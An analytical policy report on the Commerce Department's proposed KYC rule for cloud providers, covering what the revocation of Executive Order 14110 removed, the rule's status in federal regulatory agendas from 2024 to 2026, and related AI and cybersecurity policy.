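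The Bureau of Industry and Security was also very busy with other rules. *Taking Stock*, the law firm ArentFox Schiff's review of the bureau's last months under Biden, describes rules hundreds of pages long, "sometimes more than one per day". In September 2024 the bureau put new export controls on quantum computers and chipmaking technology. In October it introduced a program for approved foreign data centers and a set of rules on spacecraft. On 5 December it restricted high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and more chipmaking equipment, and added 140 organizations to its trade blacklist. In mid-January it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set worldwide license requirements for advanced chips and the weights of certain AI models, and a day later it issued a rule on due diligence by chip manufacturers.

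Most of that was export control work, but the cloud rule was handled by a different part of the bureau, the Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services. Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *BIS Cloud KYC Rule Proposed* lists both the cloud order and the AI order among the executive orders the office was carrying out. The chip rules may have taken up the time of senior officials and lawyers, but not necessarily that of the people drafting the cloud rule.

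Rules on foreign technology in American supply chains competed more directly with the cloud rule. On 6 December 2024 the bureau issued final procedures for reviewing transactions involving such technology. In January it asked for comments on regulating drones and issued a rule restricting Chinese and Russian technology in connected vehicles. The bureau could evidently finish rules in this field during those months, so a heavy workload explains the delay only if officials also gave the cloud rule a lower priority. The filings and law firm accounts discussed here contain no public statement of such a decision.

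The timetable was also optimistic given the department's past pace. Commerce had published an interim version of the December procedures on 19 January 2021, the day Trump signed the cloud order, and took almost four years to finalize them. It had needed more than two years to review 21 comments on the cloud order and issue a proposal. To meet its December target, it would have had to address 522 comments in about eight months.

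## What the revocation of Executive Order 14110 removed from the proposal

On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, one of the two presidential orders behind the proposal. Biden had used it to add the training report and identity checks by foreign resellers to the cloud rule that Trump ordered in 2021 through Executive Order 13984. The revocation cancelled Biden's instructions on both subjects and the powers he had delegated to carry them out. The proposal was not withdrawn, and most of the draft regulation rests on Executive Order 13984.

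### What Biden ordered

The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) contains the AI order, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, and the letter he sent with it to Congress. He presented the order's cloud provisions as a further response to the cyber emergency that Obama had declared in 2015. The preceding provisions, on reports from AI developers, used a different statute, and Commerce handled them in a separate rule.

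Section 4.2(c) of the order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to propose regulations requiring cloud providers to tell Commerce when a foreign customer used their services to train a large AI model whose "potential capabilities" could serve malicious cyber activity. The report had to include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. The Secretary could ask for more, and Commerce's proposal added details such as the type of chip and past security breaches. Providers would also have to stop any foreign reseller from selling their services unless it reported its own customers' training runs. Commerce filed the proposal on 26 January.

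The same section required the Secretary to decide which technical conditions made a model reportable, and it set a default until then. A model met the default if it required more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and was trained on a cluster of machines in one data center, with network connections of over 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical capacity of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. A cluster running at that capacity would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The draft regulation did not repeat the default, because Commerce planned to set the conditions in later interpretive rules. The revocation therefore removed the only numerical threshold the government had attached to the training report.

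Section 4.2(d) gave the Secretary 180 days, until 27 April 2024, to propose regulations requiring American providers to ensure that their foreign resellers verified the identity of foreign customers and kept records on them. The section's list of records closely followed the one in Executive Order 13984 but left out the national identification number. Section 4.2(e) authorized the Secretary to issue rules and use the President's IEEPA powers for both the training reports and the reseller checks.

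### The revocation and the reviews

The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revokes 78 presidential documents, including the AI order, which is 59th on the list. Trump gave no separate reason for revoking it, and his own cloud order is not on the list.

Section 3 of the revoking order directed the heads of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council, two White House policy bodies, to review the government's actions under the revoked orders and "take necessary steps to rescind, replace, or amend such actions as appropriate".

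Three days later Trump ordered a second review, this time only of AI policy. Section 5 of the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) required his science adviser, his special advisor for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser to "immediately review" all "regulations, orders, and other actions taken pursuant to" the AI order. They had to identify any that might conflict with or obstruct a new policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Agency heads then had to "suspend, revise, or rescind such actions", or propose doing so, as appropriate and consistent with the law. Officials had to grant any available exemptions until those changes were final.

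Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110 three days before he issued this order, and section 5 of the new order required a review of the actions taken under the old one, not their automatic cancellation. The online policy navigator of the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, incorrectly describes the new order as revoking Executive Order 14110 "and all actions taken under it". The mistake may come from the opening section, where Trump wrote that the new order "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives", though none of the later sections revokes a policy by name.

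Trump reported the revocation to the Speaker of the House on 17 March 2025. In his letter, in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), he confirmed that the national emergency over malicious cyber activity "remains in effect". The revocation therefore ended one set of measures under the emergency, but other measures can still be based on it.

### What revocation does to an unfinished rule

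The revocation cancelled Biden's instruction to Commerce to propose regulations, which made little difference because Commerce had proposed them a year earlier. The loss of the delegated power matters more. IEEPA gives its powers to the President, and the Secretary of Commerce can use them only as far as a President has delegated them. Commerce can no longer rely on section 4.2(e) to make any part of the proposal final, and would need a delegation in another order.

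The revocation did not automatically withdraw or revise the proposal, which had no legal effect before then. Trump's second order provides for agencies to suspend, revise or rescind actions taken under the AI order, which implies that those actions survived its revocation. Suspending a proposal makes little sense, but Commerce could rescind it by withdrawing it or revise it by publishing a new version.

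A final rule would have been harder to remove, as the AI Diffusion Rule shows. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding that rule. More than a year later, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026), the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations, but the bureau was not enforcing it. If Commerce had finished the cloud rule in December 2024, providers' duties could also have remained in the Code after the administration lost interest in them.

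### Which order supports which duty

In the explanatory part of the proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security attributed most of the duties to either Executive Order 13984 or Executive Order 14110, the AI order. The draft regulation's formal citation of authority lists IEEPA, the National Emergencies Act, Executive Order 13984 and Executive Order 13873 (a 2019 order on technology supply chains), but not Executive Order 14110. Commerce may have thought it had enough authority without the AI order, but an oversight is at least as likely, because the explanatory part repeatedly relies on that order for the training report and the reseller checks.

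The table lists the draft regulation's provisions in sequence. Where the bureau did not attribute a provision to either executive order, the assignment is based on the duty the provision serves.

| Draft section | Content | Authority | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| § 7.300 | Purpose of the rules | Both | The text names both orders, but creates no duty of its own. |
| § 7.301 | Definitions | Both | The cloud terms mostly come from 13984. "Foreign reseller" and most of the AI terms come from 14110. |
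| § 7.302, except (c) | Providers' CIPs, identity checks and records | 13984 | Section 1 requires rules on verifying foreign customers and keeping records on them. |
| §§ 7.302(c) and 7.303 | Foreign resellers' CIPs, and ending relationships with resellers that do not comply | 14110, and arguably 13984 | Section 4.2(d) of 14110 expressly requires reseller checks. 13984 refers to resellers and sub-lessees. |
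| § 7.304, providers' own CIPs | Certifications to Commerce | 13984 | Neither order mentions certifications, but these help Commerce enforce the identity checks. |
| § 7.304, resellers' CIPs | Certifications collected from resellers | Same as § 7.303 | These have no use without the reseller checks. |
| § 7.304, AI training | Descriptions of how providers detect large training runs | 14110 | These serve the training report. |
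| § 7.305 | Inspections and compliance assessments | Both | Inspecting a provider's CIP serves 13984. Assessing the risk that a foreigner will train a dangerous model serves 14110. |
| § 7.306 | Exemptions | Both | Section 1(c) of 13984 covers providers, accounts and customers. Section 4.2(d)(iii) of 14110 covers particular foreign resellers. |
| § 7.307 | Special measures | 13984 | Section 2 sets out both measures and applies them to reseller accounts. |
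| § 7.308 | Training reports, including those from resellers | 14110 | Section 4.2(c) requires them. 13984 does not mention AI. |
| § 7.309 | Prohibitions and penalties | IEEPA, through whichever order supports the duty | 13984 sets no penalties of its own, so Commerce used those in the statute. |
| § 7.310 | Reporting violations to Commerce | Same as the duty violated | The public may report violations but does not have to. |

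The identity checks on providers' own customers and the special measures therefore still have their original authority. The certifications and exemptions that go with the checks do too, except for the parts on resellers and AI. Commerce would have to remove the reference to the AI order from the statement of purpose. It could keep the definitions, because the draft sets them out in full without relying on the AI order's text, but most of the AI terms would serve no purpose without the training report.

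In Commerce's estimates, the parts tied to the AI order made up a small share of the proposal's cost. Educating foreign resellers and processing reports from resellers and reports on AI training came to about 14 percent of the low estimate and about 10.5 percent of the high one. These shares are rough because the bureau did not separate the AI reports from the reseller paperwork, but they suggest that a provider worried about the cost of checking customers gained little from the revocation.

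The exemption would also become more valuable, because it did not excuse providers from filing training reports. Without those reports, an exempt provider's main continuing duty would be to keep its abuse-deterrence program up to date and send Commerce an annual notice about it.

### Can the older order support duties on foreign resellers?

Some of the reseller provisions do not depend on the AI order. A foreign reseller is a foreign customer of an American provider, so Executive Order 13984 supports a check on the reseller's own identity. The special measures also apply to foreign persons who offer American cloud services to attackers, so the Secretary could restrict or prohibit such a reseller's account.

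Section 4.2(d) of the AI order required a rule under which American providers would ensure that their foreign resellers checked their own foreign customers. Without that section, it is unclear whether a provider's duty extends beyond the reseller. If a company in Singapore rents servers from an American provider and rents them out to 300 customers of its own, the provider's duty may cover only the company.

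The text of Executive Order 13984 supports a good argument that it covers the Singapore company's 300 customers. The order requires standards for verifying "any foreign person acting as a lessee or sub-lessee", and a sub-lessee is someone who rents from a renter, as these customers do. The order also defines an account as "a formal business relationship established to provide IaaS products to a person", without stating that the relationship must be with an American company, so under that definition the customers have accounts too. The opening paragraph of Trump's order names foreign resellers as part of the problem because they make it easier for foreign actors to "evade detection".

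Officials and reporters were discussing resellers well before the AI order. In its advance notice, the Department of Commerce (2021) described foreign persons who "obtain or offer for resale" American cloud accounts and use them for attacks. Nextgov's *Commerce Seeks Comment to Implement Trump Cybersecurity Order on Logging Foreign Actors* (2021) also highlighted the treatment of resellers in Trump's order, which some observers had connected to an attack on Microsoft's Office 365 software. Resellers were therefore part of the subject under that order, but this does not establish that Commerce had the power to impose every duty it later proposed.

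The main argument against this reading is that Commerce did not interpret the order this way in 2024. Its Bureau of Industry and Security cited the phrase about sub-lessees when it explained why American resellers should count as providers. Under the bureau's interpretation, the sub-lessee is the foreign customer of an American reseller, and the phrase does not cover the customers in Singapore. The bureau attributed the checks by foreign resellers to the AI order alone. Biden's letter to Congress described his requirements as "additional", which suggests he thought the earlier order had left a gap.

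But a President may order an agency to do something that it already has the power to do. Section 4.2(d) required the Secretary to propose a rule on foreign resellers, which does not prove that the Secretary lacked the power to propose one before. Section 7 of Executive Order 13984 lets the Secretary use all of the President's IEEPA powers "as may be necessary to carry out the purposes of this order". One of those purposes is to help investigate foreign attackers, and if resellers did not have to identify their customers, an attacker could avoid the identity rule by renting from a reseller.

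The 2021 order probably supports some duty on American providers to find out who is behind a reseller's account, either by checking the reseller's customers themselves or by contractually requiring the reseller to do so. Its support is weaker for the rest of the draft's reseller program, particularly the annual certification for every reseller and the 30-day limit for ending a relationship. Commerce could defend these requirements as ways of enforcing the checks, but the 2021 order mentions neither, and a provider challenging them could reasonably argue that they depended on the revoked order.

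If Commerce relied on Executive Order 13984 for resellers, it would also have to justify leaving out national identification numbers for resellers' customers as well as for providers' own. Executive Order 13984 includes these numbers in its minimum list of information to collect, while Executive Order 14110 did not require them from resellers' customers.

### Two readings of the training report

The simplest reading is that revoking the AI order removed the training report from the proposal. The Bureau of Industry and Security attributed the report only to section 4.2(c) of that order, and Trump's Executive Order 13984 mentions neither AI nor training. Trump's order requires providers to keep records on foreign customers, whereas the training report would have made them send information to the government without a request. He dealt with reporting to the government separately, in section 3,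 where he asked for recommendations on how to encourage it, so a compulsory report seems a poor fit for his order.

The subject of the reports is also a difficulty, because training a model on rented chips is not in itself malicious activity as Trump's order defines it, even if someone could later use the model in an attack. The draft would have required reports based on what a model could do, so most of the customers reported might have had no connection to any attack. The capabilities Commerce covered even included generating disinformation, which would not necessarily compromise any computer system.

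On the other reading, Commerce could still require a narrower report. Section 1 of Trump's order lists what the regulations must contain "at a minimum", so Commerce may add requirements, and section 7 gives the Secretary broad powers to carry out the order's purposes. IEEPA also allows the government to demand reports on transactions within its scope. On this view, Commerce could require a provider to report when it knows, or has reason to believe, that a foreign customer is training a model to attack computer systems. The duty to report would depend on the customer's suspected purpose, not on the model's size or general abilities.

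This version would be much easier to connect to Executive Order 13984 but much less useful, because it would mostly miss customers whom the government did not already suspect. The Brazilian software company in the earlier example would be reportable only if the provider had reason to suspect it of planning attacks. Providers rarely know why a customer is training a model, and a capable attacker would be unlikely to tell them.

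Special measures may offer a firmer basis for requiring reports of large training runs, because section 2 of Trump's order lets the Secretary "impose conditions on" accounts as well as prohibit them, and does not define or limit those conditions. The Secretary could plausibly require the provider to report any large training run on an account as one such condition. This would allow the Secretary to get reports even without evidence that a particular customer planned an attack, as long as the finding covered the customer's country. The requirement would apply only to the person or country in the finding, and Commerce would have to issue the identity rule first. It is uncertain whether a court would accept a reporting duty as a condition on an account.

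IEEPA alone would not let Commerce require the full report, because the only delegation written for training reports was in the revoked order. Trump or a later President could restore that delegation with a new order under the same emergency, without waiting for Congress. Commerce would still have to answer the objection, raised by Salgado and Litt while the AI order was in force, that the Stored Communications Act forbids such reports. That objection could also apply to the narrower versions, since they too would give the government customer records without a subpoena.

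On balance, Commerce no longer has adequate authority to require the report as drafted in § 7.308. It could arguably impose a narrower duty tied to malicious cyber use, especially as a condition imposed through a special measure, but it would be relying on general language in an order written for a different problem.

### What the reviews decided

The two reviews that Trump ordered in January 2025 do not appear to have produced a published decision on the cloud proposal, and neither order required the reviewers to publish their findings. The only documents that Executive Order 14179 named for revision were two memoranda from the White House budget office, which officials had to revise within 60 days. In his March letter to the Speaker, Trump reported the revocation of the AI order but no result from either review.

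On 13 March 2026 the White House announced that the Bureau of Industry and Security had withdrawn a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation", which it had submitted for review on 26 February. That rule concerned the AI Diffusion Rule, so its withdrawal was not a decision on the customer identification proposal. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) quotes the government's description of the rule as a plan to rescind parts of the diffusion framework and replace them with a more streamlined framework.

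The reviewers may have said nothing about the proposal because it had no legal effect and needed no action, or because they never considered it separately. The identity checks were largely outside the second review because Commerce had proposed them under Trump's own order. The training report was clearly within it, but officials could have used the new policy to justify either dropping the report or keeping some version of it, since Trump's stated aims included both economic competitiveness and national security. Cloud companies had warned that the proposal would drive customers abroad, but the report would also have given the government information about foreign AI developers without limiting what American developers could train.

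## The rule in the federal regulatory agendas, 2024 to 2026

Neither of the reviews that Trump ordered in January 2025 led to a published decision on the proposal. The clearest public sign of Commerce's plans for it is the Unified Agenda, the government's periodic list of rules that agencies are preparing, have finished or have dropped. In both 2024 editions, Commerce expected to issue a final rule next. Published summaries of the two editions since then do not mention the rule, so they do not show whether Commerce withdrew or postponed it.

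### Five stages and no binding dates

The Regulatory Information Service Center's *Introduction to the Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2026) sorts rules into five stages. At the prerule stage, an agency is deciding whether or how to start a rulemaking. At the proposed rule stage, its next step is to publish a proposal or close the comment period. At the final rule stage, its next step is to publish a final rule or an interim final rule (one that takes effect before the agency has considered public comments on it). Rules at these three stages are "active".

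Long-term actions are rules that an agency is still developing but does not expect to move forward within 12 months. Completed actions are rules that the agency has finished or withdrawn since the last edition, so a reader has to open the entry to find out which.

The agenda's dates are predictions, and it "does not create a legal obligation" to meet them, so agencies can act earlier or later. An agency that doesn't know its next step can enter "Next Action Undetermined". The Federal Register's *Regulatory Flexibility Agenda* (2025) explains that, under the statute behind part of the agenda, an agency need not act on the rules it has listed and may act on unlisted rules.

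Commerce had already twice sent the cloud rule to the White House for review without listing it in that year's spring agenda. It sent the advance notice in August 2021 and the proposed rule in August 2023, according to Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that tracks security regulation. The fall 2023 agenda did list the rule, in an entry that described the identity checks, exemptions and special measures under Executive Order 13984 but did not mention AI.

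### From a target date to a missing entry

The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarized the spring 2024 agenda for importers and exporters. Its list includes a final rule on the malicious use of US cloud services, targeted for December 2024. The firm gave no RIN, but it noted that Commerce had published the proposed version in January 2024. It used almost the same wording in the title of its article on that proposal, *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use*.

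Commerce still listed the rule at the final rule stage in the fall 2024 agenda. *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule*, a summary by the trade news service Export Compliance Daily, lists it at that stage under its official title.

The Trump administration released the spring 2025 Unified Agenda on 4 September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Second Trump Administration Releases First Unified Agenda, Listing Upcoming Regulations* (2025). Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* does not list the cloud rule among the proposed and final rules.

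The Department of Commerce's *2026 Unified Agenda of Regulations* (2026) follows the spring 2025 edition, since there was no fall 2025 edition. It covers planned activity from November 2025 through October 2026. The White House released it on 3 July 2026, when two thirds of that period had passed.

The table uses these published summaries, which are less complete than the official entries. It also covers two other rules that readers could confuse with the proposal. One would require reports from AI developers, and the other concerns cloud products supplied by foreign adversaries.

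| Edition | Customer identification rule (RIN 0694-AJ35) | Reports by AI developers | Foreign adversaries' cloud products | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | Final rule expected December 2024 | Not mentioned | Proposed rule expected November 2024 | Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg |
| Fall 2024 | Final rule stage | Final rule stage | Proposed rule stage | Export Compliance Daily |
| Spring 2025 | Not mentioned | Final rule stage | Proposed rule stage | Export Compliance Daily |
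| Spring 2025 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Proposed rule expected September 2025 | Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg |
| 2026 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Related rules among long-term actions | Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg |

### Postponed, withdrawn or left out of the summaries

Commerce may have moved the cloud rule to the long-term list in 2025. Neither Export Compliance Daily nor Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg published a long-term list for that year's edition of the agenda, so their summaries would not show such a move. Export Compliance Daily also published no list of completed rules. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg listed only two withdrawn rules, one on crime-related export controls and the other on the grouping of countries for export licensing.

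Both outcomes were common at the time. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Trump's 2026 Unified Agenda* (2026) counts 645 long-term actions across the government in fall 2024 and 807 in spring 2025. Completed actions, including withdrawals, rose from 37 to 910. The Congressional Research Service noted that the withdrawals could include rules that the Biden administration had been working on in late 2024 but that the new administration no longer appeared to be pursuing. The cloud rule fits that description, but many rules that Commerce kept also fit it.

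The 2026 summary is more informative because Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg covered every category: rules expected within a year, long-term actions, completed rules and withdrawals. The cloud rule does not appear in any of these categories. The firm considered the rule relevant to its clients in 2024, so it would have had some reason to include it again if Commerce had listed it.

But the firm's summary named only 14 completed or withdrawn items for the whole Commerce Department, one of them covering more than one rule, while the GW Regulatory Studies Center counted 29 for the Bureau of Industry and Security alone. The firm therefore omitted about half of the bureau's items, and a withdrawn cloud rule could be one of those. Its spring 2025 summary also left out the AI developers' reporting rule and the planned rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule, which Export Compliance Daily had found at the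 final rule stage.

The rule could also have continued under another Regulation Identifier Number (RIN). Agencies sometimes merge or split rules, and the agenda has a field for related RINs. Nothing in the summaries suggests this happened to the cloud rule, but they mostly omit RINs, so they might not show it.

Commerce's list of priorities is even weaker evidence. In its 2026 *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities*, the department named three rules from the Bureau of Industry and Security: an export rule implementing the AI Action Plan, a process for adding products to the copper tariffs, and looser export controls on drones. It did not name the cloud rule. But the fall 2024 statement, which named four of the bureau's rules, also omitted the cloud rule, even though the agenda still listed it at the final rule stage.

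The rule's disappearance from the summaries therefore does not establish that Commerce withdrew it. By September 2025 the department probably no longer expected to issue a final rule within a year. Settling the question would require searching for RIN 0694-AJ35 among the online agenda's long-term and completed actions, which have a separate search. LeadingAge's *Federal Register Publication of the 2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the Federal Register printed its version of the 2026 agenda on 14 August, but that version is not enough because it covers only rules likely to have a significant effect on many small businesses or other small entities, and existing rules due for periodic review.

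A separate White House list of rules under review shows that no final rule was close in the fall of 2026. The cloud rule would have to pass that review before Commerce could make it final. The *Executive Order Review Search Results*, with entries up to 21 October 2026, contain 173 pending items. Two came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, one on space-related exports and the other titled only "Change to the EAR" (Export Administration Regulations). Neither has the cloud rule's RIN. Commerce could have submitted the rule after that date, but the White House took about five months to review the proposed version, from August 2023 to January 2024.

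### The rule for AI developers

Biden's AI order also led to a proposed rule for American AI developers. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that companies report to it every quarter if they were training models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or planned to within six months. Companies with very large computing clusters would also have had to report. The bureau could then have asked for more information, including about security measures and safety test results. Companies would have reported on their own activities, not those of foreign customers.

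Biden had ordered both reports in section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110. The order was the reason for the whole developer rule, but most of the cloud proposal did not depend on it. Export Compliance Daily found the developer rule still at the final rule stage in the agenda's spring 2025 edition, more than seven months after the revocation, while the cloud rule was missing. This suggests that the revocation did not automatically remove unfinished rules.

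The developer rule's legal basis may explain part of this. Commerce proposed it under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on the industries that national defense depends on, and not under IEEPA. Commerce already has regulations for surveys of the defense industrial base, so it could argue that it did not need Biden's order to collect such reports. It could not argue this for the training report, because that report relied on a delegation of IEEPA powers that Trump had revoked.

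Officials may also have carried the entry over from the previous edition. Its listing at the final rule stage is weak evidence that the Trump administration intended to make American developers file the reports, and Commerce had not issued a final version of that rule either. The entry does show that revoking Executive Order 14110 did not by itself take a rule off the active list, so the revocation alone cannot explain what happened to the cloud rule. Someone at Commerce or the White House presumably made a separate decision about each rule.

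### Cloud products from foreign adversaries

The spring 2025 agenda includes a planned rule on cloud computing in the technology supply chain, which is separate from the customer identification rule for foreigners buying from American providers. The supply chain rule concerns Americans buying cloud services from companies that a foreign adversary owns, controls or directs.

The two rules are easy to confuse because the same office within the Bureau of Industry and Security handles both. The law firm adds to the confusion by writing in its summaries that the supply-chain rule would "impose export controls", but the Department of Commerce describes the program as a power to prohibit or restrict the acquisition, import, installation or use of risky foreign technology in the United States. The supply-chain rule would not require an American provider to check its customers' identities or report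 their AI training.

Commerce has repeatedly delayed this rule too. In the spring 2024 agenda, the target date for a proposal was November 2024. In the spring 2025 agenda, it was September 2025. Commerce also apparently split the subject in two. The rule's title in the fall 2024 agenda covered both data centers and cloud computing. By spring 2025 the title covered only cloud computing, and the agenda had a new entry, at the final rule stage, for networking equipment and services in data centers.

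In the 2026 edition, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg found an interim final rule on certain data-center transactions among the long-term actions. The firm's long-term list also includes a broader proposal on technology from foreign adversaries, which may cover cloud services, although the summary does not mention them. Commerce had therefore postponed at least part of this work without abandoning it, and may have done the same with the customer identification rule.

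### The freeze and the ten-for-one order

On 20 January 2025, the day he revoked the AI order, Trump told agencies to stop proposing or issuing rules until an agency head he had appointed, or that person's delegate, had reviewed and approved them. The White House budget director could allow exceptions for emergencies and other urgent matters, including national security. Commerce had missed its December target, so the unfinished cloud rule was subject to the freeze.

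The freeze could delay the rule but did not withdraw it. Once Trump's Commerce Secretary took office, he could approve a final version. The bureau was able to issue restrictive rules later in 2025, such as an October interim final rule that extended export restrictions to many subsidiaries of companies on two federal lists. The freeze therefore explains little about why the cloud rule remained unfinished in 2026.

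Executive Order 14192, which Trump signed on 31 January 2025, has lasted longer. For every new regulation, agencies must identify at least ten existing ones for elimination and keep the cost of planned regulations within a budget. A new rule counts against an agency if it imposes net costs, as the cloud rule would. The Bureau of Industry and Security's high estimate is that the rule would cost $171.7 million a year, above the $100 million at which a rule normally counts as "major".

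Agencies went far beyond the ten-for-one target in the order's first year. The government's *Regulatory Reform Report* counts 646 deregulatory actions and five significant regulatory ones in fiscal 2025, a ratio of 129 to 1. A rule imposing an expensive new duty on American cloud companies would have been unusual that year. But the order did not stop agencies from planning costly rules. In the 2026 agenda, the GW Regulatory Studies Center counted 45 active major rules that agencies had designated as regulatory.

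The order also excludes regulations related to a "military, national security, homeland security, foreign affairs, or immigration-related function". Commerce would have a good case for using this exclusion, because the cloud rule rests on a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks and the bureau announced the proposal as a way to advance national security. But the rule would mostly regulate routine sales by American companies to ordinary foreign customers. The administration would have to decide whether the exclusion applied, and if it wanted the rule, it would probably decide that it did.

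The national security exclusion may also matter because of section 4(c) of the order, which the Congressional Research Service quotes. Under that section, an agency may not issue a regulation missing from the latest agenda unless the White House budget director approves it in advance in writing or the law requires otherwise. In 2021 and 2023, Commerce could send the cloud rule for review without having listed it. If the rule is missing from the 2026 edition and the exclusion does not apply, Commerce would now need that written approval before issuing a final version. Commerce would not need the approval if the rule is on the long-term list, which is part of the agenda.

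## The 2025 AI Action Plan and later cybersecurity policy

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, its cyber strategy of March 2026 and three executive orders on cybersecurity, the Trump administration told Commerce neither to finish the cloud rule nor to drop it. It did recommend mandatory customer checks in the DNA synthesis industry, so it does not object to customer checks in principle.

### The AI Action Plan

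The White House released *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July 2025. After an introduction describing a race for global dominance, it lists recommended actions for federal agencies under three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. The pillars, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), mention neither Executive Order 13984 nor the 2024 proposal, and none of the recommendations is about identifying cloud customers. Cloud companies appear mainly as suppliers. For example, the plan recommends that the Defense Department arrange priority access to their computers in a national emergency.

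The plan's recommendations on export enforcement are the most relevant to the customer identification rule. The White House described "denying our foreign adversaries access to this resource", meaning advanced computing power for AI, as a matter of national security. It recommended that Commerce and two White House offices explore using location verification features on advanced chips to make sure the chips are not in countries of concern. Commerce would also work with intelligence officials to find out where smugglers were diverting chips, and would check more often how buyers in high-risk countries were using them.

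These measures mostly concern where a chip is rather than who is renting it. If a Chinese company rented a thousand chips in a Virginia data center, a location check would only confirm that the chips were in Virginia. Under the 2024 proposal, the provider would have had to identify the company and might have had to report its training run. The White House's stated aim of denying access is therefore broader than its recommendations. The White House may have overlooked remote use or expected Commerce to address it through export rules.

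The plan also covers foreign AI projects, which were the subject of the training report. The White House recommended that intelligence agencies, the Energy Department, Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and others collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier projects with national security implications. CAISI, which tests AI models, would also evaluate Chinese models for censorship and look for backdoors in adversaries' AI systems that Americans use. But CAISI can test a model only once it exists, whereas a training report could have reached Commerce while the model was still in training. Intelligence agencies might learn of a project that early, but they would have to find it without a cloud company's help.

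On cyber defense, the AI Action Plan proposed a center for sharing information about threats to AI security, guidance on AI vulnerabilities, and updated incident response procedures. These measures would help potential victims protect themselves but would not make it harder for an attacker to rent a server. One recommendation tells agencies to share information on AI vulnerabilities as they carry out Executive Order 14306, Trump's cybersecurity order of June 2025. Although the plan cites this order, it does not mention the cloud order.

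The deregulatory recommendations threaten the proposal most. The White House praised Trump for rescinding Biden's AI order, which it said had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". It asked its budget office to work with every agency to revise or repeal rules that "unnecessarily hinder AI development or deployment", and its science office to ask businesses which federal regulations were holding AI back. A cloud company could have answered by asking Commerce to withdraw the 2024 proposal, although an unfinished rule does not hinder anyone yet. The training report was a more obvious target than the identity checks, which would have applied to all cloud customers, whether or not they used AI.

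Another recommendation could make customers harder to identify. The White House wanted to develop spot and forward markets for computing power, like those for commodities, to help startups and academics who can't afford long contracts with the largest cloud companies. If buyers could resell computing power, providers would often not know who was using their machines. The reseller checks in the 2024 proposal were meant to address this.

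### Customer checks for DNA synthesis

Laboratories can order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, and the White House was concerned that AI could help malicious actors make dangerous pathogens. The White House recommended requiring every institution that receives federal research funding to use suppliers with "robust nucleic acid sequence screening and customer verification procedures". It also wanted the government to enforce this requirement instead of relying on "voluntary attestation", and proposed a way for suppliers to share data to spot fraudulent or malicious customers. In section 3 of his 2021 cloud order, Trump had similarly asked for recommendations on information sharing among cloud providers.

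The administration recommended customer checks for DNA synthesis, so it does not oppose KYC on principle. It could still reject such checks for cloud services, because the two differ in several ways.

A DNA supplier sees what the customer orders. If someone with no connection to a laboratory asks for part of a dangerous virus, the sequence and the customer's identity together give the supplier good reason to refuse. A cloud provider rents out a general-purpose machine and often can't tell what the customer runs on it, so it would have to rely much more on the identity check, which a capable attacker may be able to pass with a false identity.

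The White House also proposed to act through federal research grants. A university with a grant would have to choose a supplier that verified its customers, but a privately funded company could still buy from one that did not. The same method would probably work less well for cloud services, since most cloud customers are not involved in federal research. Commerce had instead proposed to regulate the cloud companies directly.

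Finally, the DNA recommendation does not distinguish between Americans and foreigners. Suppliers would not have to sort one from the other, and an attacker would gain nothing by pretending to be American. Executive Order 13984 and the emergency behind it concern foreign threats, so Commerce could not simply copy this feature.

### Executive Orders 14144 and 14306

Four days before he left office, Biden signed Executive Order 14144, *Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2025), in which he called for more accountability from cloud providers. Its specific cloud provisions concern the security of the government's own systems, and its section on identity checks concerns fraud against public benefits programs. Biden did not instruct Commerce to finish the customer identification rule, although it had missed its December target only weeks earlier.

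Trump amended Biden's order on 6 June 2025 through Executive Order 14306, published in the Federal Register as *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025). The table shows what happened to the parts most relevant to cloud abuse and identity checks. FedRAMP is the federal program that approves cloud services for government use.

| Part of Executive Order 14144 | Content | After Executive Order 14306 |
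|---|---|---|
| Section 1 | Policy statement, including accountability for cloud providers | Replaced by a statement that does not mention cloud providers |
| Section 3(b) | Trials of phishing-resistant sign-in at civilian agencies | Deleted |
| Section 3(d) | FedRAMP policies to get cloud providers to recommend secure settings for agencies | Kept |
| Section 4(g) | Guidelines for protecting the access tokens and encryption keys that cloud providers use | Kept |
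| Section 5 | Digital identity documents and other identity checks for public benefits | Deleted |
| Section 9 | Sanctions on "any person" responsible for serious cyberattacks or supporting them | Limited to foreign persons |

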